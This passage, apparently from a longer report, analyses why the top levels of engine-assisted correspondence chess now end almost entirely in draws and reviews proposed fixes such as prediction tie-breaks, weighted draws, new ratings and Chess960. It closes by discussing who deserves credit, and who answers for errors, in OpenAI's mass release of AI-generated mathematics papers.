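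This procedure still tests only the explanation. Nobody questions the player, so the adjudicator cannot tell whether the player worked out the plan or copied it from a language model. Most players will also never face the test. A postmaster who forwards moves until checkmate gets the full point without explaining anything.

Since 2026, the ICCF has made an exception for players who die during an event. If the player had made at least one move and had not lost any game in the event on time, any games that no substitute takes over go to adjudication. The adjudicator must accept a claim of a win for the dead player even if it comes without supporting analysis, and may look for the win independently. The player still gets the point only if the position justifies it.

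A living player who reached the same position and submitted no analysis could get at most a draw. The dead player can get a win because the win is for the moves already played, and the written analysis only helps show an adjudicator that they were good enough.

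## The 32nd world championship and the loss of decisive games

Jon Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship, whose final ran on the ICCF's server from June 2020 to October 2022. Each of the seventeen players met every other player once, and 119 of the 136 games were drawn. Edwards won two games and drew fourteen. He finished level with three other players and took the title because his tie-break score was a quarter of a point higher. Berliner had won the fifth final by three points.

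### Four players on nine points

Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, printed the results of the whole field.

| Place | Player | Rating | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edwards | 2525 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 68.25 |
| 2 | Lecroq | 2568 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 68 |
| 3 | Osipov | 2499 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 68 |
| 4 | Neto | 2567 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 68 |
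| 5–11 | Seven players | 2416–2574 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 8.5 | 64.5 |
| 12 | Michalek | 2480 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 8 | 60.25 |
| 13–14 | Moll, Kochemasov | 2554 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 64 |
| 15 | Schwetlick | 2470 | 1 | 13 | 2 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 16 | Pessoa | 2524 | 0 | 15 | 1 | 7.5 | 59.75 |
| 17 | Bock | 2562 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 1.5 | 11.75 |

The tie-break is the Sonneborn-Berger score, which adds the final scores of the opponents a player beat to half the scores of those the player drew with. All four leaders had beaten Steffen Bock. Edwards had also beaten Miroslav Michalek, who finished on 8, while the other three had beaten players who finished on 7.5. That half point gave Edwards his quarter-point lead. The lead also depended on other players' games. If Francisco Pessoa had beaten Bock instead of drawing with him, Horacio Neto, who had beaten Pessoa, would have been level with Edwards on the tie-break.

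Bock lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, apparently without being outplayed. In the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*, a member ran a couple of his losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) concluded that he had forfeited nearly all his games, but the Chess.com post *32nd ICCF WC statistics* counts all 17 decisive games as resignations. None of these accounts gives his reasons.

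Only four of the games that did not involve Bock were decisive. Edwards almost certainly beat Michalek because Michalek made a clerical error. Edwards told Carter (2022), in the interview *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that an opponent had entered the wrong move, "instantly hanging a piece and the game". He did not name the opponent, but his only other win was against Bock. Michel Lecroq beat Thomas Schwetlick, who allowed a checkmate in a position that Edwards thought was otherwise even. Neither Edwards nor The Spectator describes how Neto beat Pessoa.

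In the remaining decisive game, which was genuinely contested, Sergey Osipov gave up a rook for a bishop against Schwetlick, built an attack around a strong knight, and won in 46 moves. The Spectator called this the only ordinary decisive result among the 120 games that did not involve Bock. Even in this game, Edwards thought Schwetlick had chosen a dubious opening.

Lecroq's win over Schwetlick helped Edwards because Osipov had also beaten Schwetlick, whose low score hurt both players' tie-breaks. Edwards realised that he would be champion if all the remaining games were drawn, and they were. He gives the number of those games as 38 in one account and 47 in the other.

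### The game against Osipov

Before play started, Edwards estimated that the winner would need two or three more wins than losses. With Black he looked for the quickest draw, and drew eight games uneventfully. With White he looked for ways to keep the game complicated, but found almost none against his opponents' usual defences. Against Osipov he chose an unfashionable line of the Vienna Game, which kept most of the pieces on the board behind a fixed pawn structure. He then spent thousands of hours trying to win.

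White's natural plan was to advance his pawns on the king's side of the board. But Osipov, playing Black, had started to walk his king to the other side. Edwards therefore wanted to block the queen's side first, by making Black push a pawn from b6 all the way to b3. His plan had four steps:

1. Threaten to advance White's own b-pawn, so that Black would stop it by playing a pawn to a4.
2. Attack the pawn on a4, so that Black would have to defend it by moving the b-pawn to b5.
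3. Force that pawn on to b4.
4. Force it on to b3, where neither side's pawns in that corner could move.

White's king could then shelter in the blocked corner while his rooks moved to the g-file and broke through on the other side. Edwards told Carter that engines confirmed the target position was winning but did not suggest how to reach it.

Osipov played the pawn to a4 on move 29. The second step took until move 71, because White had to bring a knight, a bishop and the queen to particular squares without allowing Black any activity. The fifty-move rule also limited White, because the last capture or pawn move had been Black's 33rd. Edwards kept the count on a whiteboard. Osipov once declined to exchange bishops, partly, Edwards suspected, to keep the count running. The b-pawn moved with about a dozen moves left in the count.

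That restarted the count, but Edwards writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he abandoned the plan because he believed forcing the pawn on to b4 would take more than fifty moves. He exchanged pawns on move 79 and obtained a strong passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn could stop) in the centre. He finished a pawn ahead, but the players agreed a draw after 119 moves.

In his other two accounts, he blames the rule less and describes the exchange on move 79 as a tempting opportunity that had suddenly appeared. White had also restarted the count with a pawn move on move 75 and had another pawn move or two in reserve, though each would have changed the structure he was trying to preserve. The rule clearly made a very slow plan harder, but it is uncertain whether the plan would have worked without it.

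The engines gave little guidance during the manoeuvring because they scored a dozen or more moves the same, at about 0.3 of a pawn in White's favour, even after five days of analysis. Edwards takes this as proof that they could not find the plan. But the scores would also be the same if Black could hold the position against all of those moves. Edwards has shown that his target position wins, but not that White could force it. He still thinks he missed a win somewhere and is looking for it.

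Edwards does suspect that he made one mistake, on move 18, when he moved a rook to the c-file and allowed Osipov to exchange a second pair of minor pieces (knights or bishops). He would now put the rook on the next file to keep a bishop for the later attack. The engines reject that move after a deep search. If he is right, this was another decision in which a long-term plan mattered more than an engine's score.

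### Draws in 32 finals

CCLA has counted the results of the first 32 ICCF finals, leaving out 22 early games whose moves are missing.

| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1950–1984 | 1,059 | 396 | 37.4% |
| 11–15 | 1981–2002 | 562 | 240 | 42.7% |
| 16–20 | 1999–2011 | 560 | 338 | 60.4% |
| 21 | 2005–2008 | 105 | 72 | 68.6% |
| 22 | 2007–2010 | 136 | 80 | 58.8% |
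| 23 | 2007–2011 | 136 | 86 | 63.2% |
| 24 | 2009–2012 | 136 | 101 | 74.3% |
| 25 | 2009–2013 | 120 | 90 | 75.0% |
| 26 | 2010–2015 | 136 | 112 | 82.4% |
| 27 | 2011–2014 | 136 | 120 | 88.2% |
| 28 | 2013–2017 | 136 | 116 | 85.3% |
| 29 | 2015–2018 | 136 | 123 | 90.4% |
| 30 | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31 | 2019–2022 | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32 | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |

The 15th final, which began in 1996, had a draw rate of 36%, about the same as in Berliner's day. The 16th began in 1999 and was the first in which more than half the games were draws. Commercial programs reached grandmaster strength at about this time, so engines are the obvious explanation, though the players also changed from one final to the next.

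Stronger human play can raise the draw rate too. The Spectator notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 over-the-board title match between Steinitz and Zukertort were decisive, compared with under 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. Carlsen could prepare with an engine, though he could not consult one during play.

Bock's games account for all of the apparent fall in the draw rate between the 30th and 32nd finals. Without them, 116 of 120 games in the 32nd were draws, or 96.7%. One player's circumstances had also lowered the rate in the 28th final. *The Draw Problem in Advanced Chess* reports that Nikolai Papenin, the highest-rated player at the start, wrote that he had "no time for chess" because of the war situation in his native Crimea. He lost six games, one of them on time. The blogger calculated in July 2015 that the rate would have been 94% if all six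 had been draws. On the final figures, it would have been just under 90%.

Players had also dropped out of earlier finals. ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final* records three defaults by the last-placed player among 35 decisive games. In the 32nd final, Bock's losses made up most of the decisive games. By contrast, the last-placed player in ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final* drew 13 games and lost only three.

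### The German semi-final and a section from 2025

All seven players advanced from one semi-final section of the 47th German championship, which was played by post. All 21 games were drawn, so each player had three points, no wins and a Sonneborn-Berger score of nine. Andreas Bartsch, the German federation's tournament director, said in *The Draw Problem in Advanced Chess* that this had never happened before and that nobody could have anticipated it. The seven players made up nearly half of the 15-player final. Bartsch planned to draw lots in later events if the tie-breaks failed, though he called this unsporting.

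An ICCF table from 2025 shows a similar result among players of very different ratings. Six of the seven players, rated from 1938 to 2410, tied for first. Each of them beat the seventh player, who was rated 1525, and all 15 games among the six were draws. The Elo formula gives a player rated 2410 an expected score of 0.94 against one rated 1938, but their game was also a draw.

We can't use such sections to estimate how common all-draw results are, because people notice them for being extreme. But these sections show that officials were wrong to assure the blogger that only the very strongest players would be affected.

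### How many games it takes to find the better player

To see what draws do to the measurement of skill, count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose two players meet repeatedly. Let d be the share of their games that are decisive, and p the better player's share of the decisive games. The better player's mean result per game is

m = dp − d(1 − p) = d(2p − 1).

The variance of a single result is d − m², because the result squared is 1 in a decisive game and 0 in a draw. Over n games, the standard error of the mean, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is √((d − m²)/n). Statisticians often ask for a lead of two standard errors before they rule out luck. Setting m equal to that lead gives

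n = 4(d − m²)/m².

In every row of the table below, the better player wins three decisive games for every one lost, so p is 0.75. The last column uses the Elo formula to convert the expected score into a rating advantage.

| Share of decisive games | Mean result per game | Games needed | Rating advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 28 | 89 points |
| 10% | 0.05 | 156 | 17 points |
| 2% | 0.01 | 796 | 3 points |

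A finalist plays only 16 games, one against each rival, but the better player would need 28 even if half of all games were decisive. If 10% were decisive, they would need almost ten finals' worth of games, and if 2% were, about fifty. In the 32nd final, excluding Bock's games, 3.3% of games were decisive, which implies 476 games, or about thirty finals.

These figures are also optimistic. Because of luck, a player whose true advantage equals two standard errors will show a lead that large only about half the time. And a final compares players by their total scores, so luck affects both scores.

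When only 2% of games are decisive, even a player who never loses would need 196 games to establish superiority. Each decisive game may be more informative when such games are rarer, because the better player may win a larger share of them, but the 196-game figure already assumes that the player wins them all. Andrey Kochemasov, who had won the 30th championship, drew all 16 of his games in the 32nd and finished fourteenth. With so few decisive games, his placing is no good reason to think that he had become weaker than the players above him.

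### Ratings when everyone improves

A federation could in principle pool many tournaments and rely on ratings, but ratings suffer from the same lack of wins and losses. In 2021 the ICCF asked Glickman, a Harvard statistician, to redesign its rating system. In *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, Glickman (2025) reports that about 95% of ICCF games between top-rated players end in draws. He found that the old Elo-based system barely moved these players' ratings and separated them less clearly. He also found that, in almost 150,000 results from 2016 to 2022 between players 50 points apart, the chance of a draw rose steadily with the players' average rating and seemed to level off only near the top.

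A rating also can't show an improvement that everyone shares, because it depends on results against other rated players. For example, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, compared 3.9 million slow over-the-board games from before and after the September 2020 release of Stockfish 12, the first version to use a neural network. The draw rate rose from about 24% to 28%, while the median rating fell from 1951 to 1928.

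Ben-Moshe and Genesove found a similar rise in draws, of about four percentage points, when the same two players met again with the same colours, so a change in who was playing does not explain it. There was no upward trend before 2020. After the rise, players rated 2000 drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before it, and players rated 1700 about as often as those rated 1906. They think players at all levels improved by studying with the new engines, and that weaker players gained more.

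The timing is consistent with this, but the study does not show that Stockfish caused the change. The data contain results and ratings, not moves, preparation or engine use. The comparison also leaves out March 2020 to August 2021, when the pandemic disrupted tournaments, so anything else that changed players' habits in those 18 months could have contributed. The players could not use engines during their games, so even a proven effect of four points would come from better preparation and would be weak evidence of how much engines raise the draw rate when players consult them on every move.

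### Does the player still matter?

One explanation for so many draws is that human skill no longer matters, because any competent person with a good engine can draw. The 2025 section supports this, since a player rated 1938 drew with five opponents, some of them rated hundreds of points higher. Part of Edwards's account supports it too. He writes that in three of his games with Black in the final, "the computer was permitted to find the draw", because his opponents chose lines in which an engine could easily find one.

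Edwards rejects the general claim and challenges anyone who thinks they could draw using Stockfish on a laptop to prove it. He attributes the draws to grandmasters who know how to work with engines and spend huge amounts of time on their games. After retiring in 2010, he played full time, for years at 12 hours a day. He also owned two servers that together examined nearly 100 million positions a second, which makes it hard to separate his skill from his equipment. To show that engines are necessary, Edwards says Russian players did badly in the correspondence Olympiad mainly because sanctions had cut them off from powerful computers. If he is right, hardware can decide results even among experts.

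Skill may still matter by preventing losses. When a player notices that an engine's top-ranked move leads to trouble and chooses another, the resulting draw looks the same as one in which nothing went wrong. Sawiniec saved half a point against Hradecky in this way, and Osipov may have done so many times against Edwards. Glickman's finding that stronger players draw more often fits this explanation. But stronger players may have better computers or let them run longer, and Osipov answered almost every move within a day.

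The ICCF could test this by entering engines without human partners in its tournaments and checking whether they lose more often than the players. In the faster freestyle events of 2014 and 2017, the players had little or no advantage over engines alone.

The results of the 32nd final mostly reflect something other than chess skill. Of the 17 decisive games, 13 were lost by a player who seems to have stopped competing, one was decided by a wrongly entered move, and another by an overlooked mate. Illness, war and running out of time can also cause losses in any event that lasts for years. When nearly all other games are draws, one such loss can decide the title.

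Carefulness is arguably a skill too. Edwards told Carter that opponents who move quickly run a high risk of entering the wrong move. But if a player wins the championship because he happened to be paired with a careless opponent, the result depends on the opponent's carefulness rather than his own. It seems most likely that skill still prevents some losses, but that the wins separating the leaders are now too few and too accidental to show which of them is more skilled.

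A championship has to pick a winner, and Ron Langeveld's defence of high draw rates, that the games are still worth replaying, doesn't address this. He later shared the 31st title with Christian Muck and Fabian Stanach. According to *The Draw Problem in Advanced Chess*, he called those who disagreed with his defence "mediocre". The blogger replied that playing through one draw of 75 or 100 moves after another is boring, and that ordinary players' entry fees keep the federation going. Tastes differ, and Edwards chose his draw with Osipov as the game that best showed what a person can add.

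Edwards told chess magazine readers that there was "still a role for humanity". He was more worried in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, written for computer scientists, where he called the game a canary in the coal mine and predicted that accountants, doctors, artists, lawyers and taxi drivers would find their professions under stress within a decade. His evidence comes only from chess, where neither side can do better than a draw if the other makes no serious mistake. Most professional work has no such limit, so better tools need not make everyone's results the same. But if they do make results more alike, it will take many more cases to tell which practitioners are better.

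## New tie-breaks, ratings and starting positions

By late August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the final of the 34th world correspondence championship, and every one was a draw (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The final no longer separates the top players. The championship still attracts entrants, and entries for its preliminaries rose by almost 23% over 2025. Tani hopes that seventeen qualified players will want to play in the 35th final.

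The ICCF has tried a new tie-break, a new rating system and a championship with shuffled starting positions. Nickel and others are also testing a way to score some draws higher than others.

### Why the usual tie-breaks fail

When players tie in an individual round robin, where everyone plays everyone else, the ICCF first ranks them by number of wins. Of two players with the same score, the one with more wins also has more losses, so this rule rewards taking risks. If the players are still tied, the ICCF uses the Sonneborn-Berger score, which rewards good results against opponents who did well, and then the results of the games between the tied players.

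None of the three tie-breaks can separate the players if every game is drawn. In an event with n players, everybody then has (n − 1)/2 points and no wins. The Sonneborn-Berger score is half the total of the opponents' scores, or (n − 1)²/4, which is 9 in a section of seven and 64 in a world final of seventeen. The games between tied players are draws too. The players stay tied unless the organiser has added another tie-break at the end of the list and announced it by the time the start list appears.

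The ICCF also normally requires a player to have more wins than losses to win a prize, a promotion or an event's title. If everybody draws every game in a promotion section, nobody is promoted. Read literally, the rule would also leave a world final without a champion if all its games were drawn.

### Predicting the opponent's moves

Marjan Šemrl proposed a tie-break that produces a winner even in a drawn game. An ICCF working group tested it and described it in detail in *Prediction Criterion System* (2024). ICCF's congress approved it that year, and since January 2025 organisers of individual round robins have been able to use it as the first tie-break.

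It relies on conditional moves. The organiser picks a range of moves, and the working group recommended moves 11 to 40. With each move in that range, a player must enter at least one prediction of the opponent's next move, along with a reply to it. If the opponent plays the predicted move, the server plays the reply and the predictor scores a point. Whoever has more of these points at the end of the game gets one point in the tournament's tie-break column, regardless of the margin.

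If White makes 15 correct predictions, Black makes 14 and the game is drawn, each player gets the usual half point and White also gets the tie-break point. If both make 14, the tie-break point goes to Black. The working group gave Black this advantage partly because White moves first and enters the first prediction. It also wanted every contest to have a winner, which it thought would make players more combative and reduce collusion. In a 17-player final everyone plays Black eight times, so the rule favours nobody overall.

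Under the original 2025 rules, the better predictor got the tie-break point even after losing the game. The winner of a decisive game gets the point automatically under ICCF's 2026 rules.

Players score much higher if they predict several moves at once. ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System*, the guidelines for an open tournament in memory of the Slovenian organiser Janko Bohak, gives an example that begins on move 11. If White predicts only Black's next move and gets it right, the server plays White's reply at once. Black then moves again before White can enter another prediction, and White gets one point. If White instead enters a line that correctly predicts Black's next five moves, White gets five points.

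A player who guesses each of the opponent's moves correctly with 80% probability would collect about 24 points from 30 moves by always entering long lines, but only about 13 by predicting one move at a time. A wrong guess carries no direct penalty, since the line just stops. The main drawback of a long line is that the player's own replies are binding. If the opponent follows it for ten moves, the player makes ten moves without looking at the position again.

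The working group chose moves 11 to 40 to limit luck. Before move 11, players might abandon openings they know well to avoid being predictable. After move 40, many endgames offer a wide choice of drawing moves, and guessing which one an opponent will pick is mostly luck.

### Insight or a copy of the engine's line?

Šemrl believes the system brings back a human factor that correspondence chess lost more than fifteen years ago. Under it, players could no longer start an engine, go "walking the dog for a few hours" and send the result. Šemrl reports thinking about games again between moves and hardly daring to look at opponents' replies. That is a benefit to players even if the tie-break turns out to be a poor measure of skill.

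The prediction contest produces results much faster than chess. Suppose one player predicts 80% of the opponent's moves and the other 75%, with each guess independent of the rest. Over 30 moves, the better predictor wins the contest about 68% of the time, averaged over both colours. At that rate, 28 games would be enough, by the same formula that gave 476 for the 32nd world final. But those games would show who predicts better, and the better predictor may not be the better chess player.

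The main difficulty is that engines make predictions too. An engine normally shows the moves it expects from both sides along with its recommended move, so a postmaster can enter them on the server as conditional moves. These predictions will often be right against another postmaster who uses the same engine. A player who finds out which program the opponent runs, and for how long, should do even better, but this takes research into the opponent's equipment.

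The working group expected players to look for moves outside the computer's suggestions, because those moves would surprise the opponent. This might sometimes lead to a good idea that the engine had missed, but more often it will probably mean choosing among equally good moves. Edwards's engines gave a dozen or more moves the same score for much of his game with Osipov. Even with just three equal moves, a player who picks one at random will be predicted correctly only a third of the time. A script could pick at random as well as a person could, and doing so would not improve the chess.

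Another weakness of the tie-break is that it counts predictions of forced moves. Anyone can predict that an opponent will recapture a queen, and such a prediction scores as much as one that took a week of analysis. CCLA's testers leave forced moves out of their match rates for this reason. A player who has no idea what the opponent will play can also satisfy the rules by predicting an absurd move and answering it.

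Still, a sensible player will not commit to ten moves without checking them, because one bad reply can lose the game, and half a point on the main score outranks any number of tie-break points. To that extent, the system rewards players who analyse further ahead than they otherwise would. How much further is an open question, which could be tested simply by entering an engine that copies its own expected line into the server and seeing where it finishes.

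Members of the working group had played a test event by June 2024. All the games finished by then were draws, and the group reported that the new column made "a clear difference between the players". Some difference was almost certain because every drawn game now had a winner in that column, and random numbers would also have separated the players. The presentation does not compare the resulting order with the players' ratings or the quality of their moves, which would have been a more useful test.

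The October 2025 guidelines for the Janko Bohak Memorial extended the experiment to an open event and had the server show both players' running totals beside each game. In ICCF-sponsored events with this tie-break, the federation also drops its requirement that players win more games than they lose, so someone could win a prize or a promotion by drawing every game and predicting well.

### Points for a better draw

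Nickel's 2015 open letter proposed scoring some draws differently. Ten years later he organised a test of a related idea from Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist who also donated $2,000 in prize money. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) announced a 78-game tournament beginning that November. Its thirteen players included ten correspondence grandmasters, and the field was stronger than in any of the last three world finals. According to Nickel, around 98% of games in many tournaments are usually drawn.

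Under Rutar's system, as Rutar and other readers described it below the article, a win scores 5–0, a draw in which one side has more material scores 3–1, and an even draw scores 2–2. One reader added that any draw before move 31 also counts as even. In Nickel's tournament these points only break ties, so a win is still worth more than any draw.

Rutar gave the example of a rook against a knight, an ending that is usually drawn. The side with the rook would get 3–1. The players would still have to secure that score, because a knight fork of king and rook could change it to 2–2 or even 1–3. Rutar expected correspondence players to agree to the 3–1 result rather than play on. He also expected the system to increase White's advantage, so an even draw would count as a success for Black, and White would have a reason to avoid lifeless openings.

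The obvious objection is that material is a crude measure of who played better. One reader pointed out that the side with less material is sometimes winning, and feared that players would stop playing sacrifices and gambits. Edwards beat Cruzado Dueñas by turning down a line that would have left him with a useless extra pawn. Under Rutar's system, that pawn would have earned him a 3–1 draw, assuming that a single pawn counts. But the system would also have rewarded Edwards for the extra pawn he had at the end of his draw with Osipov.

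The system might give people more to do, but only until a programmer adapted an engine to the new scoring, which would not be hard. Ordinary engines and tablebases treat all draws as equal. If an engine scores two lines at 0.00 and only one leaves an extra knight on the board, the player has to notice the difference and aim for the right one.

Readers were divided over the new scoring. One wrote that chess cannot be scored like Go and that players win, draw or lose. Another asked why correspondence chess did not ban computers if draws were such a nuisance, and thought that engine tournaments had made correspondence chess unnecessary. The German grandmaster Karsten Müller was more hopeful and called earlier tests quite promising. Nickel said the tournament was meant to show both whether the scoring could break ties and how it affected the games. If the scoring does make players fight for small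 advantages, spectators may get more interesting draws, which a count of predictions cannot give them.

### A rating system that expects draws

The rating system Glickman designed for the ICCF tries to get more out of the results that players already have.

Under the old Elo-based system, a draw between players with equal ratings changed neither rating. A player who drew with someone rated 200 points lower scored 0.5 against an expected 0.76 and, with a typical adjustment of ten times the difference, lost 2.6 rating points. If nearly all games are drawn, such a system gradually pulls everyone's rating towards the middle of the field.

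Glickman's remedy was to make the chance of a draw depend on how strong the players are. Leaving out the advantage of the white pieces, a simple model of this kind gives players A and B strengths a and b, and makes the three results likely in these proportions:

- A wins: e^a
- B wins: e^b
- draw: e^(c + (1 + g)(a + b)/2)

Dividing each by the sum of the three gives its probability. The number c sets how common draws are in general, and g sets how quickly draws become more common as players get stronger. If g were zero, two equal beginners would draw as often as two equal grandmasters. If g is 0.5 and two players rated 2000 draw 75% of their games, two players rated 2400 draw about 90% of theirs.

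Suppose draws are that common when a player meets someone 200 points weaker. The model then predicts that the stronger player will win about three games for every loss but score only 0.53 per game, because most games are drawn. A draw is now close to the expected score, so it barely changes the stronger player's rating.

In the model, a draw between strong players is also slight evidence that both are strong. With g at 0.5 and a 90% draw rate between equal players, a draw raises both ratings a little. A loss lowers a rating 29 times as much as a draw raises it, and more than twice as much as a win raises it. These values are only illustrations, but the pattern follows from the formula whenever g is positive. Such a system mainly rewards players for not losing, which may well be the skill that matters most in engine-assisted chess, though it does little to attract spectators.

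However, no formula can extract much information from a draw that everybody expected. The ICCF acknowledges this by publishing a rating deviation (RD) with each rating to show how uncertain it is. It now calls a rating "fixed" once the RD is 120 or less, whereas it used to require 30 finished games. If the RD works like an ordinary standard deviation, as it does in Glickman's earlier systems, a player with a fixed rating of 2400 and an RD of 120 could plausibly be anywhere between about 2160 and 2640.

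Titles depend on ratings too. To earn a norm, a player must score at least as much as someone with the minimum rating for the title would be expected to score against the same opponents. If all the opponents have exactly that rating, drawing every game is enough.

The ICCF has recently awarded many more of its higher titles. Frerichs (2026), in *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner*, counts 27 new grandmasters and 119 new senior international masters, the next title down, up from 14 and 21 in the previous report. The new figures cover 14 months rather than 12, but the monthly rate for senior international masters still rose almost fivefold. Frerichs does not explain the increase, but a title distinguishes players less when many more of them earn it.

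### Shuffled starting positions

Chess960 addresses the problem by changing the starting position. The pawns begin on their usual squares, but the pieces behind them are shuffled, with the bishops on squares of opposite colours and the king somewhere between the rooks. These rules allow 960 arrangements, and Black's mirrors White's. Madonia writes in *Chess 960 Events* that the former world champion Bobby Fischer announced the game in 1996 because he wanted creativity and talent to count for more than memorised openings.

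Correspondence players could always look up openings, but Chess960 takes that research away. The server draws a new starting position for each pairing, so opening manuals and databases of past games are little help. Yet opening research was also one of the areas where people had added most to their engines' analysis, as Edwards did with his two novelties. The engine can still analyse an unfamiliar position as soon as it appears, and has days to do so.

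The ICCF has run Chess960 events for years. The 2017 blog post *Correspondence Chess and Chess960* describes a World Cup series already in its third cycle. The 2026 rules added a world championship, with preliminaries, semi-finals and a final that will normally have 17 players. For the first final, the ICCF will invite the top 15 or 17 players on its separate Chess960 rating list, going down as far as 25th place if some decline.

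The Chess960 World Cup for the federation's 70th anniversary suggests that the new final may have as many draws as the old one. Seven players met each other twice in the World Cup's final, making 42 games. When 40 had finished, ICCF's table showed 33 draws, six losses on time, all by the same player, and only one other decisive game. Ruggeri Laderchi (2025), in *Report of the Non-Title Tournaments Commissioner*, notes that one of the time losses followed a serious blunder. The last two games were evidently drawn as well, making 35 draws in 42 games, or 35 in 36 without the time losses.

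The losses on time did more to shape the table than the chess did:

| Player | Final score | Score if the six time losses had been draws |
|---|---|---|
| Koshmak | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Muljadi | 7 | 6 |
| Csiba | 6.5 | 6 |
| Block | 6.5 | 6 |
| Sinsuat | 6 | 6 |
| Fuchs | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Last-placed player | 3 | 6 |

Iurii Koshmak would still have won, thanks to the only decisive game that was not lost on time. But the player who finished last would have shared second place with four others.

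None of the standard tie-breaks could separate Tibor Csiba and Benjamin Block. Each had one win, by time forfeit, and a Sonneborn-Berger score of 37, and they had drawn both their games with each other. The organiser had added a final tie-break favouring the player with the lower Chess960 rating at the end of the event, which gave Csiba third place. They split the third prize of €150 equally, which seems fairer for two identical results. The event lasted almost four years, and ICCF (2026) admitted in its final report that the forfeits had left many players dissatisfied.

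Weaker or more mixed fields do produce more wins. In a Chess960 preliminary group that began in March 2025, an early ICCF table shows seven draws in the first 13 games. Five of the six wins were against a player rated 1678, hundreds of points below everyone else. The other players drew six of their seven games against each other.

These samples are small, and a final between the highest-rated Chess960 players would provide a much better one. People may also enjoy Chess960 because every game starts from a position that neither player has studied. But shuffling the pieces does not make it harder for two engines to draw.

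## Credit for AI-assisted mathematics and computer science

Strong engines left correspondence players with very few wins to take credit for, whereas AI now produces more mathematical results than mathematicians can read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), one mathematician said that a human who had done this would win the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, with "no questions asked". Because a model did the work, it is hard to say who should get the credit.

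### What people did at each step

Mathematicians had posed the problems that AI solved, often decades earlier. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that AI's greatest successes in mathematics up to that summer had come on questions from Paul Erdős, who posed thousands. In May, for instance, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Erdős made in 1946.

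OpenAI chose which problems to try but does not seem to have been very selective. It gave the model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

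Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 235 full solutions, or one for every 17 problems tried. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the price of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI paid between $1,700 and $17,000 for each full solution.

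People may have done more of the writing in OpenAI's earlier releases. For the ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, people used the model that produced the arguments to turn them into manuscripts. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's statement about this in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In October, OpenAI promised better citations and clearer explanations in its future papers.

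On any one problem, a person who sends a single prompt is close to what Hradecky called a postmaster, because almost anyone could have sent that prompt.

Chess is a poor comparison for access, though. Anyone can download Stockfish, so a postmaster has no advantage over other players. Only OpenAI could use this model, and its staff could solve problems that better mathematicians elsewhere could not. The ICCF's 2026 rules avoid this imbalance, at least on paper, by letting players consult only publicly available sources.

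The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) wants AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. Its nine members, mathematicians and physicists including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, came together after OpenAI approached some of them about an external advisory board. They are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

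In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which appeared a week before OpenAI's release, they also asked for a record of how the AI produced each result:

- the name of the model, the prompts and a summary of its reasoning
- the time taken and the estimated cost
- how the company came to use AI on that problem
- for a large release, how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

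OpenAI followed part of this advice. It published the number of problems attempted and the average amount of computing used, but Leech and colleagues found prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of the proofs. OpenAI also used its own repository, although AGMAI had asked companies to use archives that no AI company controls.

In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what procedure it had followed and that such a report "would never pass peer review". He was wrong to add that the failure rate was unknown, since OpenAI had published the number of attempts. But credit is hard to assign without the prompts. "Solve this problem" and "try combining these two methods" are both single prompts, but only somebody who knew the subject well could have written the second.

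### Who answered for the sign error

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 other papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

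OpenAI itself took responsibility for the error. In August, when some experts accused the company of research misconduct over earlier results, a spokesperson had already told Scientific American, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results" (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026).

But the penalty was small. A correspondence player can lose a game because of an engine's bad move, whereas OpenAI lost 0.4% of its manuscripts and was slightly embarrassed. A young mathematician who had to withdraw three papers in a day would probably find it harder to get a job. The more results an organisation publishes at once, the less each mistake harms it, unless somebody penalises it for each one.

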